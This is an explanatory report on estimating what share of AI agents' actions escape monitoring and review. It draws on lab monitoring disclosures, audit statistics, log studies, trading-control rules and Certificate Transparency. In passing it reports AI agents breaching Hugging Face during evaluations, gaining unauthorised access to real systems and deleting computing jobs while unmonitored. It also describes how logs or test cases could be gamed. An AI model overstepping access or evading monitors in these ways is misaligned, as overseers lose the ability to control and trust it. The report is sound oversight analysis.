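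OpenAI's figure also covers only internal coding, and a company can monitor nearly all of its coding traffic but much less of its other AI work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were being evaluated. In August, OpenAI extended its monitoring requirement to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations involving tools, for models above a certain capability, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI had not required monitoring for all such work before. If so, the March figure could have been correct and still given little reassurance about evaluations.

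OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it, so a company has a financial reason to define the monitored category narrowly.

### What a risk-weighted figure would need

To turn 99.9% into a risk-weighted figure, OpenAI would need a list of all the ways its staff and systems run AI agents, including evaluations, training and homemade tools. It should be able to compile much of this list from its computing records, because even a homemade tool has to run the model somewhere. It would then need, for each one, the number of sessions, what the agents could affect, how often they do something harmful and how bad the results would be.

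The last two are hard to estimate, especially for disasters that have never happened. IT Brief UK reports about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level, and many of the moderate ones came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. An alert rate from monitored coding sessions may not apply to homemade tools, and it is little guide to rare catastrophes. OpenAI could still group sessions by what the agent can change and publish coverage for each group. Readers would learn more from separate figures, such as a hypothetical 99.99% of sessions on ordinary code and 80% of sessions with access to model weights, than from another decimal place on the total.

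A detailed breakdown could also show a misaligned model or a dishonest employee where nobody is looking. Anthropic withheld certain weaknesses in its monitoring from its public report, partly to keep them out of future training data. That precaution is reasonable, but a company could still give the breakdown to an outside auditor and publish the auditor's conclusion.

### Figures from other laboratories

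*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies report the share of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment. It identifies only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about such after-the-fact monitoring.

Anthropic's figures come closest to that recommendation. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the rates from the company's August 2026 report. They cover most internal users.

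| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools | Outputs only | All |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Outputs only | 5% |
| Potentially impactful actions from the most common coding tools | Prompts and outputs | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and outputs | 0.2% |
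| All traffic | Prompts and outputs | 0.02%, inconsistently |

These rates don't give a single figure to compare with OpenAI's 99.9%, because the categories overlap and combining them would require the volume of each. Anthropic's approach puts more monitoring where an action could do more damage, and a low rate of random sampling can still reveal how common a problem is. But at 0.2%, almost every harmful action in that category would go undetected unless another check caught it.

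Anthropic also aims to keep logs of all critical AI development. Complete logs would help even if the monitor still read only a sample, because they would provide the total number of actions to compare with the number reviewed.

Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. It acknowledged that its earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. After OpenAI disclosed its own incident in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The office of US Representative Casar asked the company which period, models and types of evaluation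 those runs covered. Without that information, readers can't tell whether Anthropic searched nearly all of the relevant runs or only a small part of them.

Google DeepMind's figure has the same limitation. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in June that an internal prototype had analysed a million coding-agent tasks. That is enough to learn a lot about common problems, but the share of tasks it covered depends on how many the company's agents carried out in total.

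Anthropic's report also describes a failure much like JPMorgan's. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping make biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the traffic at around 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. As ai.rud.is points out, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they flagged, so the channel produced no warnings.

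Anthropic had kept transcripts, and when it searched them later it found no evidence of concerning misuse. It could have discovered the gap much sooner by routinely comparing the number of exchanges on each channel with the number its filters had checked. The comparison would have shown that the filters had checked none of the millions of exchanges on this channel.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

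Logs kept under the EU's AI Act could supply part of a denominator, the number of actions that should have been reviewed. Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, and Article 19 will place a similar duty on providers. Article 12 will require these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

This could work well for the lender's scoring agent. If it logs every score, an auditor can compare the scores with loan officers' sign-offs and find any refusals that nobody reviewed. But Article 12 doesn't explicitly require an entry for every decision. The log has to capture events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use. The Act lists minimum contents only for certain remote biometric systems, such as those that identify people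 in a crowd by their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use and who verified the results. A provider of credit-scoring software could argue that it's enough to log errors and unusual scores.

The duties also apply only to high-risk systems. The lender's money and letter agents may well fall outside that class, in which case the Act would not require logs of payments or default notices.

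Six months is also short for a yearly audit, because by January the logs from the first half of the previous year could be gone. Banks may have to keep them longer, because the Act requires regulated financial institutions to keep these logs with the records they must already keep under financial law.

A system's log of its own activity is weaker evidence than a bank statement. If logging fails, the unlogged actions are also missing from the denominator, so measured coverage may stay the same or even rise. The lender should therefore compare the number of logged scores with the number of loan applications it received. The Act doesn't expressly require that comparison, and it doesn't require deployers to publish the total number of decisions.

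### Government registers of AI use

Some governments publish registers of the AI systems they use. The registers count systems instead of individual actions, but they have the same problem, because a register can't show how many systems are missing from it.

In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out, and they reported 433. Only 5% of these were in the country's public algorithm register. Registration was not yet a legal duty, and many of the systems were experiments, so most of the missing entries were not breaches. The count of 433 may also be too low, because the auditors relied on organisations to know and report what they had.

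US federal agencies have had to publish inventories of their AI uses since an executive order in 2020. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. It found incomplete or inaccurate information in 15 of the 20 inventories, and two included systems that were not AI. Auditors can correct the entries in an inventory, but they need another source to find uses that the agency left out.

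In the UK, central government departments have had to publish records of certain algorithmic tools since February 2024. A parliamentary committee found only 33 records as of January 2025. The duty covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly, so many ordinary AI tools need no record. As with New York's hiring audits, outsiders can't tell whether a missing record is a breach. They can compare the official records with a register of automated tools that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, built partly through freedom of information requests.

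A 2023 California law required the state to list its high-risk automated decision systems, and officials asked nearly 200 state bodies to report theirs. CalMatters, a news organisation, reported in 2025 that none had declared any. Yet the state's prison system used scores that estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending. The unemployment agency had earlier used software to look for fraudulent claims, and it had stopped payments on 1.1 million claims, about 600,000 of which proved legitimate. The agencies decided for themselves what counted as high-risk, so they may have had legal arguments for leaving these systems out, but the empty list was still a poor description of how the state used automated decisions.

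Governments could use their spending records to get a better count of the AI systems that should be in the register. A finance ministry could search contracts and invoices for AI suppliers, then ask each department about any system that has no entry. This would miss free tools, systems that departments built themselves and AI features that suppliers add to software already in use. It would also turn up purchases that need no entry, but departments would at least have to explain each one.

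## Estimating what the checkpoint missed

A finance ministry can search its invoices for unregistered AI systems because most suppliers bill it. Some AI work leaves no such trail, and if the lender's loan officers draft letters with chatbots on their own phones, nobody has a complete record to compare with the checkpoint's log. The lender can still estimate how much the checkpoint missed, using methods that tax authorities developed to estimate undeclared income and ecologists developed to estimate animal populations.

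### Random audits

An auditor can draw actions at random, find out how each one took effect, and count the bypasses. Suppose 3,000 randomly drawn actions include none. If the true share of bypasses is *p*, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)<sup>3,000</sup>

This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 0.1%. For any large sample with no bypasses, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size. If the auditor finds one bypass in a sample of 3,000, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

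A limit of 0.1% still allows up to 1,000 bypasses among the 1,000,000 actions the lender's agents take in fifty days. Only 1% of the actions are consequential, so a sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 of them. Even if none of those 30 had bypassed the checkpoint, the bypass rate for consequential actions could be nearly 10%. The auditor would learn more by drawing most of the sample from consequential actions, such as default notices and loan refusals.

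The limit also covers only the actions that the auditor could have drawn. If 2% of all actions went through a bank account missing from the auditor's list, the true share of bypasses could be as high as 2.1%, even if the sample contained none. To get around an incomplete list, the auditor can draw borrowers instead of actions and reconstruct everything that happened to each borrower from their own letters and bank records. This would reveal letters that loan officers wrote on their phones. But ten actions affecting one borrower probably took the same route, so the auditor learns less from them than from ten actions drawn separately. A list of borrowers also leaves out everyone whose application the lender refused.

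Auditors also have to settle the sample size in advance. If the true share of bypasses is 0.1%, one sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of containing none. An auditor who draws ten such samples and reports only the one with the fewest bypasses has a 40% chance of reporting none.

AI developers face this problem when they keep testing a system until the results look good enough to release it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, and this limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. The classic Good-Turing estimate of that probability is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If six kinds of failure each occurred only once in 3,000 sessions, the next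 session has about a 0.2% chance of producing a new kind.

On records of real coding-agent sessions, the new limit was tighter than a simple Good-Turing limit corrected for repeated checks, and even tighter than one that allows only a single check. An auditor at the lender could use the new limit to decide when to stop looking for new kinds of bypass, such as another forgotten account. For this to work, the test sessions have to resemble real use, or the developer has to know how they differ.

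### What random tax audits found

Tax authorities have used random audits on a much larger scale. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

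People evaded almost no tax on income that third parties, such as employers and banks, had reported to the tax authority, but a substantial amount on income that only they reported. Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on the income that third parties reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income.

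The American figures show a similar pattern. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) puts the gross tax gap, the tax that people and companies did not pay voluntarily and on time, at $696 billion, or 15% of what they owed. These are still the latest figures. The IRS delayed an update planned for autumn 2025, according to *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* by Barry Johnson, who previously led this research at the agency.

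| Type of individual income | Share misreported, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|
| Third parties report it and withhold tax, as with wages | 1% |
| Third parties report most of it but do not withhold tax | 6% |
| Third parties report little or none of it, as with many small businesses | 55% |

Income in the bottom row accounts for $179 billion of the 2022 gap, nearly half of all underreporting on individual tax returns. The comparison suggests that third-party reports make people report income more honestly, but doesn't prove it, since a shopkeeper paid in cash has more chances to hide income than a salaried nurse. The Danish experiment, in which audits changed only self-reported income, makes that explanation more convincing. This gives the lender a reason to concentrate random audits on actions that no outsider records. Payments already appear on a bank statement, but a change to a borrower's repayment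 date may appear only in the lender's own system.

Even a good random audit misses things. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that examiners overlook some income, so the agency adjusts its estimates using differences in how much examiners detect, relying heavily on what the best ones find. The adjusted estimates are two to four times as large as those based only on what examiners found. Much of the published gap is a model's estimate of income that no examiner saw. It may still be too low where even the best examiners struggle, as with offshore accounts. If the lender's auditor recognised only half of the bypasses in a sample, the 0.1% limit would become 0.2%.

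A random sample can also miss rare, very large cases. The IRS warns that a small sample of people reporting incomes of $5 million or more may include none of the few who underreport enormous amounts. Similarly, a random sample of the lender's actions could miss the one payment that causes most of the damage. The 2022 figures are also based on the assumption that people comply as they did in 2014–2016, so they can't show whether compliance has since changed.

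### Capture and recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

The same reasoning works with two lists of incidents. Suppose the lender's monitor flags 200 harmful actions in a year, customers report 100, and 20 are on both lists. The monitor caught 20 of the 100 that customers reported, or 20%. If it caught 20% of all incidents, there were 1,000:

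estimated total = (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) ÷ incidents on both

= (200 × 100) ÷ 20 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 280 different incidents, which leaves 720 that neither the monitor nor the customers noticed.

With only 20 matches, the estimate is rough. Chapman's correction, commonly used for small numbers, adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, giving 966. The 95% range is about 630 to 1,310.

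That range assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident any more or less likely to be on the other. In practice, monitors and customers often notice the same obvious mistakes. Suppose there really were 1,000 incidents, 200 obvious and 800 subtle:

| Incidents | Actual number | Monitor flags | Customers report | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 200 | 120 | 80 | 48 |
| Subtle | 800 | 80 | 20 | 2 |
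| **All** | **1,000** | **200** | **100** | **50** |

The lists are as long as before, but now 50 incidents are on both. The formula gives (200 × 100) ÷ 50, or 400 incidents, although there were actually 1,000. The lender would think it had missed 150 incidents when it had missed 750. The monitor would also look good, because it caught half of the incidents customers complained about.

The estimate can also be too high. Suppose staff phone borrowers to apologise as soon as the monitor flags a mistake, and 15 of the 20 borrowers on both lists then don't complain. Customers now report 85 incidents, of which only five are on the monitor's list, and the estimate rises to 3,400. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar problem in an earlier attempt to count the citations between mathematical results. One list contained citations by label and the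 other citations by name. Writers need only one of the two, so the lists overlapped too little and the estimate was too high.

The estimate also depends on matching records of the same incident. If the monitor's record lists "account 4417" and the complaint includes only a surname, staff may count one incident as two, which shrinks the overlap and raises the estimate. The manager responsible for the monitor could lower the estimate by adding customers' complaints to the monitor's list after the fact.

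### A test on AI agents' logs

Theodoro (2026) tried the method on AI agents in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*. Theodoro recorded agents from two model families doing office tasks, then replayed the sessions, each time shutting down for up to 45 seconds the software that carries log entries to storage. A separate ledger recorded the true number of actions. Each run in the main test had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them were missing from every log.

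The estimate used three records, namely the agent's own activity log, the receiving system's access log, and the final state of the data together with any outgoing messages. Theodoro combined the two logs into one list and used the final state as the other:

actions in neither = (actions only in the logs × actions only in the final state) ÷ actions in both

This is the same formula in another form. With the lender's incidents, it gives (180 × 80) ÷ 20, or 720.

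The 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, and the estimate was typically off by about four actions. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, mostly around times when the laptop running the test went to sleep or ran on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate drops from 97% to 90%.

Without the final state, estimates from the two logs succeeded in only 10 of the 277 runs and were about 54 actions too low on average. Each shutdown stopped both logs at once, so they recorded nearly the same actions and missed the same ones. A company that keeps two logs on the same storage system would have this problem.

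Theodoro also simulated other kinds of loss and found that the estimate can be badly wrong without any warning signs. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state also could not show. The range then contained the true number only 19% of the time, though it was barely wider than before. In another, agents ran 86% of their actions through a tool that carries out many steps at once, and neither log listed the individual steps. The share of ranges that contained the true number fell to 76%, and to 20% with a second model.

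Since the result can't reveal these faults, Theodoro gives six conditions to check in the design of the system:

- No single trusted counter already numbers every action. If one does, it is usually better to read the counter.
- Records of the same action carry the same exact identifier.
- At least two logs list every action separately, whichever route it takes, and neither loses a whole batch at once.
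- One record is of a different kind from the others, as the final state was.
- Actions that the logs lose together are as visible in that record as all other actions.
- The margin of error allows for losses that come in blocks.

The fifth is probably the hardest for the lender to confirm. If an agent changes an interest rate and later changes it back, the final state shows no sign of the change, and somebody who wanted to hide it might also delete the log entry. The main test included no deliberate deletions, so it is weak evidence about them, though it is good evidence about accidental losses.

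### Independent sensors

A sensor that does not depend on the people it observes can reveal what share of their activity goes unrecorded. It doesn't have to detect everything, provided that it detects recorded and unrecorded activity equally well:

unrecorded share = 1 − (detections that match a record ÷ all detections)

Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit, has mapped fishing since 2012 from the positions that ships broadcast. Its researchers suspected that the maps missed a lot but didn't know how much or where, according to Mongabay's *AI and satellite data map true scale of untracked fishing* (2024). So they trained AI models to find and classify ships in radar and optical images from two European satellite systems, and compared the results with the broadcasts.

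*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Nature, 2024) reports that 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels in coastal waters were missing from public tracking systems from 2017 to 2021, as was 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessel activity.

Selection bias in the broadcasts also distorted the global picture of where ships fish. Asia and Europe appeared to have similar amounts of fishing, but seven out of ten fishing vessels in the images were in Asia, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Study reveals 75 percent of the world’s industrial fishing vessels are hidden*. The researchers also found many untracked vessels inside marine protected areas.

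Many of these vessels broke no rule, because the law does not require every boat to broadcast its position, and some report privately to their own governments. The satellites measured how incomplete the public record was, not how many crews broke a rule.

The lender could estimate the monitor's coverage by asking borrowers to volunteer copies of every letter they receive. If they send in 400 default notices and the monitor's record contains 88 of them, the monitor covers about 22% of notices, give or take four percentage points. This method would catch even a letter that a loan officer wrote on a phone, because the borrower still receives it. The estimate would be misleading if the volunteers differed from other borrowers, or if staff knew who they were and took more care with their letters.

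Some actions leave nothing for an outside sensor to detect. For example, if an agent decides not to offer a struggling borrower more time to pay, no letter goes out. The final-state record in Theodoro's test is the nearest AI equivalent to the satellites. There seems to be no public example of anyone using an outside sensor to measure a company's unrecorded AI activity.

### Tracing incidents backwards

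Instead of searching for bypasses, the lender can start from known harms and ask whether the actions that caused them passed through the checkpoint:

estimated coverage = harms from gated actions ÷ all traced harms

If the harms differ in size, the lender can add up their cost instead of counting them. Tracing then estimates risk-weighted coverage directly. In the earlier example, the lender could have reached the 32% figure by tracing every harm, without counting a million actions.

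Suppose the lender upholds 60 complaints in a year. It traces 19 to actions the monitor received and 31 to actions it did not, and cannot trace the other 10. Coverage is then between 32% (if all 10 bypassed the monitor) and 48% (if none did). The lower figure is more believable, since an action that reached the monitor should have left an entry. With so few complaints, either figure could be off by about 12 percentage points by chance.

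The incidents must come from a source other than the checkpoint, because if the lender added harms that the monitor had discovered, the monitor would appear to cover more than it does. Complaints also over-represent the harms that people notice. In the worked case, if borrowers complained only about default notices and other consequential actions, the traced share would be 20% instead of 32%.

A checkpoint that prevents harm distorts the estimate in a different way, because the harms it prevents never become incidents. When the lender's checkpoint stopped half of the harms from the consequential actions it reviewed, gated actions caused only 144 of the remaining 549 harms. From tracing, the lender would then estimate coverage at 26%, although the checkpoint received the same actions as before. The lender could partly correct for this by adding an estimate of the harm that blocked actions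 would have done.

AI companies trace individual incidents, as Anthropic did when an unmonitored agent deleted computing jobs. One such case proves that oversight has a gap, but estimating the gap's size would take dozens. Tracing also can't measure how well a checkpoint covers disasters that haven't happened yet.

### Test cases placed by an auditor

An auditor who can't count the real actions can create some. The auditor arranges harmless events that ought to reach the checkpoint and counts how many do:

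estimated coverage = test cases that reach the checkpoint ÷ test cases placed

For example, the auditor could open 100 loan accounts for fictional borrowers and let the payments lapse. If the agents send 100 default notices and 22 reach the monitor, coverage is about 22%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The auditor knows the total exactly because the auditor created the accounts. The same cases can also test the monitor's review. If the notices contain deliberate errors and the monitor flags 11 of the 22 it receives, it would catch only 11% of such errors overall.

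The New York State Comptroller's staff used this method when they made test calls to the city's complaints line. The department had no record of the genuine complaints it never received, so no study of genuine complaints could have shown how many there were.

Test cases only cover routes that the auditor thinks of. The fictional borrowers would test the letter agent thoroughly but might never prompt a loan officer to use a personal chatbot. Even if all 100 test cases reached the monitor, about 3% of notices could still bypass it. The cases also have to look real. Otherwise, staff might notice that 100 new borrowers never phone, and connect those accounts to the monitor before any others. The auditor also has to keep the fictional defaults out of credit agencies' files and be able to reverse any payments.

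OpenAI's tests of its internal monitor can show whether the monitor detects bad behaviour in the sessions it reads, but not how many sessions never reach it. To measure that, the company would have to place test cases in evaluations, training runs and employees' homemade tools without telling the teams that run them.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Cost | Access needed | How someone could game it | Use on AI so far |
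|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | High, about 500 hours for 3,000 actions at ten minutes each | A list of all actions or of everyone affected, plus detailed records | Leave risky actions off the list, or redraw until the sample is clean | Anthropic samples some internal traffic, and Li and colleagues tested their limit on coding-agent records |
| Capture and recapture | Low if both lists exist | Two separate lists with reliable identifiers | Copy entries from one list to the other | Theodoro's test with replayed sessions |
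| Independent sensors | From low for volunteers' letters to very high for satellites | Something outside the deployer's control that shows the actions | Find out what the sensor observes and behave better there | The final-state record in Theodoro's test |
| Tracing incidents | Low to moderate, depending on the number of incidents | Complaints or other reports, and enough records to find the cause | Settle complaints quietly, or keep no records to trace | Individual incidents, without a published share |
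| Test cases | Moderate, mostly for setting them up | Permission to create realistic cases, and the checkpoint's log | Recognise the tests and treat them differently | OpenAI's tests of its monitor, without a published coverage figure |

The satellite study used one of the more expensive methods. Global Fishing Watch's *Mapping Human Activity at Sea From Space* reports that researchers analysed 2 petabytes (two million gigabytes) of images. The lender could start much more cheaply by reviewing the complaints it already has. If most of the harm came from default notices that the monitor never received, the lender will have found its main problem without hiring a statistician.

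Test cases are the natural next step for default notices because they don't depend on borrowers complaining. Random audits are better for actions whose victims wouldn't know to complain, such as borrowers who qualified for a lower interest rate but didn't get it. Capture and recapture needs only two lists, but the lender should be suspicious of a low estimate when both lists consist mostly of obvious mistakes.

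The team that runs the agents shouldn't choose the sample, match the lists or know which borrowers are fictional. That team would usually be the first to benefit from a good result, and it could distort all of these estimates without changing the checkpoint.

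## Making unreviewed actions fail

With any of these estimates, the lender learns of a bypass only after the money has left or the borrower has opened the letter. The lender could instead make unreviewed actions fail. For example, its bank could refuse any large payment that arrives without proof of approval, just as a software repository can refuse code that nobody has reviewed. The payment would then fail whether or not the employee skipped the checkpoint deliberately.

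There are two ways to make unreviewed payments fail. The checkpoint can be the only route to the bank, or the bank can receive payments by several routes and check each payment for evidence of approval. US stock trading mainly uses the first method, and web browsers use the second.

### "Naked" access to the stock market

US stock exchanges take orders from their members, many of which are brokers. In the 2000s, some brokers let clients trade under the broker's identifier. With "naked" access, the client's orders went to the exchange without passing through the broker's systems, so the broker could not check them first.

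Clients wanted naked access for speed. SEC chairman Schapiro (2010), in *Statement at SEC Open Meeting*, said it mainly gave high-frequency traders an advantage of a fraction of a second, and compared it to lending car keys to a friend who has no licence. *"Naked access" now 38 pct of U.S. trading* (Spicer) reported an estimate by one consultancy, Aite Group, that naked access had grown from 9% of US stock trading in 2005 to 38%. Schapiro and another commissioner, Aguilar, both cited the estimate when they proposed a rule. Aguilar (2010), in *Assuring Securities Markets that are Fair, Transparent and Efficient*, wanted to reduce the "temptation" to sacrifice compliance for speed.

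The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) of the Code of Federal Regulations requires brokers to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a credit or capital limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or appears to duplicate another order. Brokers must also block trades in securities that a client may not buy or sell, and keep unauthorised people off the system. According to *Market Access*, guidance from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, the rule effectively prohibited naked access, in which clients' orders reach an exchange without passing through the broker's controls.

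The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the checks cover all orders, whether a trader types them or a computer generates them. Manual checks are enough only if the whole trade is manual, as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades in person. If an electronic system helps execute the trade, the checks must be automated.

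The broker must also have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. It must be able to watch them in real time, and nobody else may adjust them. A client can't raise its own credit limit during the day, and neither can the broker's sister company. The broker may use software from an exchange or an independent supplier, but it must investigate how the software works instead of accepting the supplier's assurances. It can hand certain regulatory checks to a client that is also a broker and knows the final customer better, but it remains responsible for them. A similar rule at the lender would stop the team that runs the agents from changing what the checkpoint reviews.

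Every year the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. This makes it harder for senior managers to treat the settings as a technical detail.

The rule leaves some gaps. It doesn't require the exchange to demand proof that the broker checked each order, so the exchange largely has to trust the broker. It also doesn't cover ordinary futures, the market where JPMorgan's surveillance missed billions of order messages. And brokers can still struggle to control very large clients. One client firm with access through the broker Wedbush had more than 10,000 authorised traders, according to the SEC's case over Wedbush's controls between July 2011 and January 2013, which the brokerage firm Themis Trading quotes.

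### The complaint about speed

Some traders objected that checks would slow clients more than brokers. *Market Access Rule Debated* (Flanagan, 2011) quotes Adam Afshar, who ran an AI-based investment firm, warning of a "two-tier market" in which brokers trade faster than their customers.

This concern is plausible, although Afshar's firm had an interest in the outcome and the article gives no measurements. The rule's checks also apply when a broker trades with its own money, but only a client's order has to pass through another firm's system. A large client could avoid this extra step by becoming a broker itself, which a small one may not be able to afford.

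Most of the lender's work can tolerate an automated check that takes a fraction of a second. Waiting two days for a person's approval is a much bigger burden, and a deployer that can approve its own agents' actions quickly may have an advantage over one that depends on an outside reviewer. The Market Access Rule offers little guidance on that problem because its pre-trade checks are almost entirely automated.

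### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had many checks in place on August 1, 2012, when faulty software cost it more than $460 million. The losses nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician missed one of eight servers while Knight was installing new code for its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The missed server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, so orders that reached this server started the old code again. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed shares and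 had not retested the old code, which now kept sending orders after a customer's order was complete.

The server therefore kept sending. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into millions of smaller orders and 4 million trades.

Knight's customer interface and order management system both checked for mistaken orders before they reached the router. Knight had no adequate check on the router's output, such as comparing the orders that entered it with those that left. The 212 original orders were legitimate, and the harm arose after the point where Knight did most of its checking. The lender could have the same problem if a loan officer approved one $800 refund and a software fault sent it 5,000 times.

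Knight's main risk monitor showed the unwanted shares accumulating but could not stop new orders. It relied on people to watch the screen, did not display the limits they were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that collected the shares had a $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to any automatic control over the firm's total exposure. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated the old code there too.

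The compliance reviews had not found the weakness. Knight's first assessment mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The written description of the controls left out whole trading desks. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he did not notice. He believed he was certifying that the controls themselves complied, so a correctly worded certificate would probably have been just as wrong.

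Knight settled without admitting or denying these findings. The SEC concluded that the rule required a check just before orders left the router, so the case isn't evidence that the rule was too weak. It shows that a firm can spend a year reviewing its controls without noticing that the most important one is missing. The SEC (2013) said the case was the first enforcement action under the rule.

### What FINRA still finds

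Brokers have had fifteen years to get used to the rule, but examiners still find some getting round the checks. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of its 2026 findings, lists several methods that the lender could easily reproduce.

| What FINRA found at some brokers | What it would look like at the lender |
|---|---|
| They excluded certain types of order from the price checks | Refunds skip the approval queue because they have a different payment code |
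| They set limits too loosely for their kind of business | Approval starts at $10,000, although most loans are for $3,000 |
| They had no proper procedure for approving temporary increases or restoring the old limit | Somebody raises the limit for a busy week in December, and it is still in place in March |
| They ran separate checks without considering them together | Each agent stays within its own limit while all three deal with the same borrower |
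| They let an exchange set the limits for them | The agents' supplier chooses which actions need approval |
| They kept no record of which systems and limits they had reviewed | The annual report says that the controls are effective and lists none of them |

FINRA doesn't say how many firms were behind each finding, so the list shows how checks fail but not how often. Most of these faults could come from neglect, although excluding aggressively priced orders from the checks also helps a trader who wants them to go through.

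FINRA's list of good practices includes "hard" blocks, which stop an order outright. With a "soft" block, staff can release the order after looking at it. FINRA suggests that staff record why they released it and that a supervisor separately review those reasons. The lender could do the same for payments its monitor has flagged.

### How browsers enforce Certificate Transparency

A website's certificate links its domain name to a cryptographic key, so that a browser can tell whether it has reached the real site. Organisations called certificate authorities issue the certificates, and browsers usually trust each authority to issue one for any site. In 2011, an authority improperly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019) describes how that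 incident showed the need for better protection.

Certificate Transparency makes such certificates easier to discover by putting them in public logs. These are the main steps, as the Certificate Transparency project describes them:

1. A website's owner asks an authority for a certificate, and the authority checks that the applicant controls the domain.
2. The authority prepares a "precertificate", which contains the same information but includes a marker that makes browsers reject it.
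3. The authority sends the precertificate to several public logs.
4. Each log returns a signed receipt, which commits its operator to adding the entry, usually within 24 hours.
5. The authority puts the receipts into the final certificate and gives it to the website's owner.
6. When somebody visits the site, the browser looks for enough valid receipts. If it doesn't find them, it refuses the connection.
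7. Monitoring services read the logs and can alert a domain's owner to a certificate that the owner never requested.

Chrome requires receipts from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and from three for longer ones. At least two of the logs must have different operators, so an attacker can't hide a certificate by corrupting a single company.

Operators also can't easily rewrite a log. The log's software turns each certificate into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the certificate changes. It combines the hashes in pairs, then keeps pairing the results until one hash remains, which the operator signs. Removing or altering an old entry would change the final hash, so anyone who had saved the earlier one could discover the change. The pairing also makes it quick to check that a log contains a particular certificate. Each round halves the number of hashes, so the operator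 of a log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes to prove that the certificate is there.

A browser usually checks the signatures on the receipts without requesting that proof, and relies on the operators to keep their commitments. In *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, Keeler (2025) accepted much of an earlier criticism that the design is complicated for the fairly weak security it provides in practice, but still considered the design useful.

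A receipt also doesn't mean anybody judged the certificate safe. The log only records it, and somebody has to notice any problem afterwards. For the lender, proof of logging would make default notices easier to count and audit, but stopping a wrongful one would take proof of approval.

### How the browsers got there

Chrome introduced the requirement in stages. From 2015, it covered a special class of certificate, and sites without receipts only lost a mark of extra verification. Chrome then applied it to particular authorities that had made mistakes, let individual websites opt in, and extended it in July 2018 to all new certificates from publicly trusted authorities. Stark and colleagues found few errors, partly because a small number of authorities could make most of the necessary changes without any action from website owners. They also doubted that the requirement would have succeeded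 if only smaller organisations had supported it. Several of them worked at Google, but they based their conclusions on measurements of web traffic.

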